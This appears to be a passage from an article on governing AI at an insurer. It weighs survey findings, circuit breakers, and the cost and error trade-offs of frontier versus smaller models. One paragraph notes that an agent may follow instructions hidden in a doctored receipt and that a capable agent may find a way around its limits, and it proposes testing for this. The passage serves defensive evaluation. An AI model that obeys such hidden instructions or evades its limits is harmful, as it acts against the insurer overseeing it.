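The 2025 governance figure comes from CIO Dive, and the figure on financial controls comes from BizTechReports' *Gartner Identifies Three Pillars for Deriving Value from AI* (2026). The rise from 13% to 21% isn't evidence of progress, because Gartner asked different people different questions. But the findings of all five surveys are consistent, and pessimism is unlikely to explain the low figure for circuit breakers.

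Gibson also reports that CIOs and IT leaders told Gartner that AI risk is growing faster than AI value in their organizations. The article gives no percentage, and neither risk nor value has a standard unit, so an insurer can't act on this finding. It can easily check, though, whether the AI agent that handles its claims has a circuit breaker.

### Whether every use needs a frontier model

Kornutick's question of whether every use needs a frontier model concerns risk as well as cost. *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI* (Martins, 2026) quotes Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer as suggesting that companies limit access to models to help control risk. Plummer also said that companies now spend 18 times more to get one successful AI project than they did two years earlier, and blamed rising prices. Heavier use could explain part of that increase, since an agent may call a model dozens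 of times to finish one task.

The savings from a smaller model depend mostly on volume. Suppose a frontier model costs one cent per email draft and a smaller one costs a tenth of a cent. At 50,000 drafts a month, the insurer would save $450 a month, which would hardly cover testing and maintaining a second model. If it also used the smaller model to sort 5 million scanned pages a month at the same prices per page, it would save another $45,000 a month.

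A model's mistakes can cost far more than running it. Suppose the frontier model costs 20 cents per claim and wrongly pays 1% of claims, while the smaller one costs 2 cents and wrongly pays 3%. On 2,000 claims a month, the smaller model saves $360 but makes 40 more wrong payments, which at $300 each cost $12,000. The insurer should keep the frontier model for claims unless a smaller one does about as well on the same test cases.

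Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 infrastructure leaders in November and December 2025 and found that 28% of AI uses fully succeeded while 20% failed outright. IT Pro's *Enterprises need to stop shoehorning AI where it isn’t needed*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that success rarely depended on how sophisticated the technology was and depended more on how well companies integrated and governed it. These are managers' opinions about their own projects, but they are plausible, because a good model can fail when it is given outdated information, such as last year's price list.

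There are security reasons to choose either model. Many smaller models can run on the insurer's own servers, so medical reports never leave the company. A less capable agent is also less likely to find a way around its limits. But a smaller model may be more likely to follow instructions hidden in a receipt. The insurer can test this by giving both models the same 100 doctored receipts.

Using several models adds work, because each one needs its own tests, contract checks and fallback. Hill suggests automatically routing some requests to a private model and others to a public frontier model, and capping what an agent can spend in one session. Routing makes sense for a large insurer with millions of requests. A small insurer could begin by moving only the scanned pages to a smaller model and keeping the emails on the current one.
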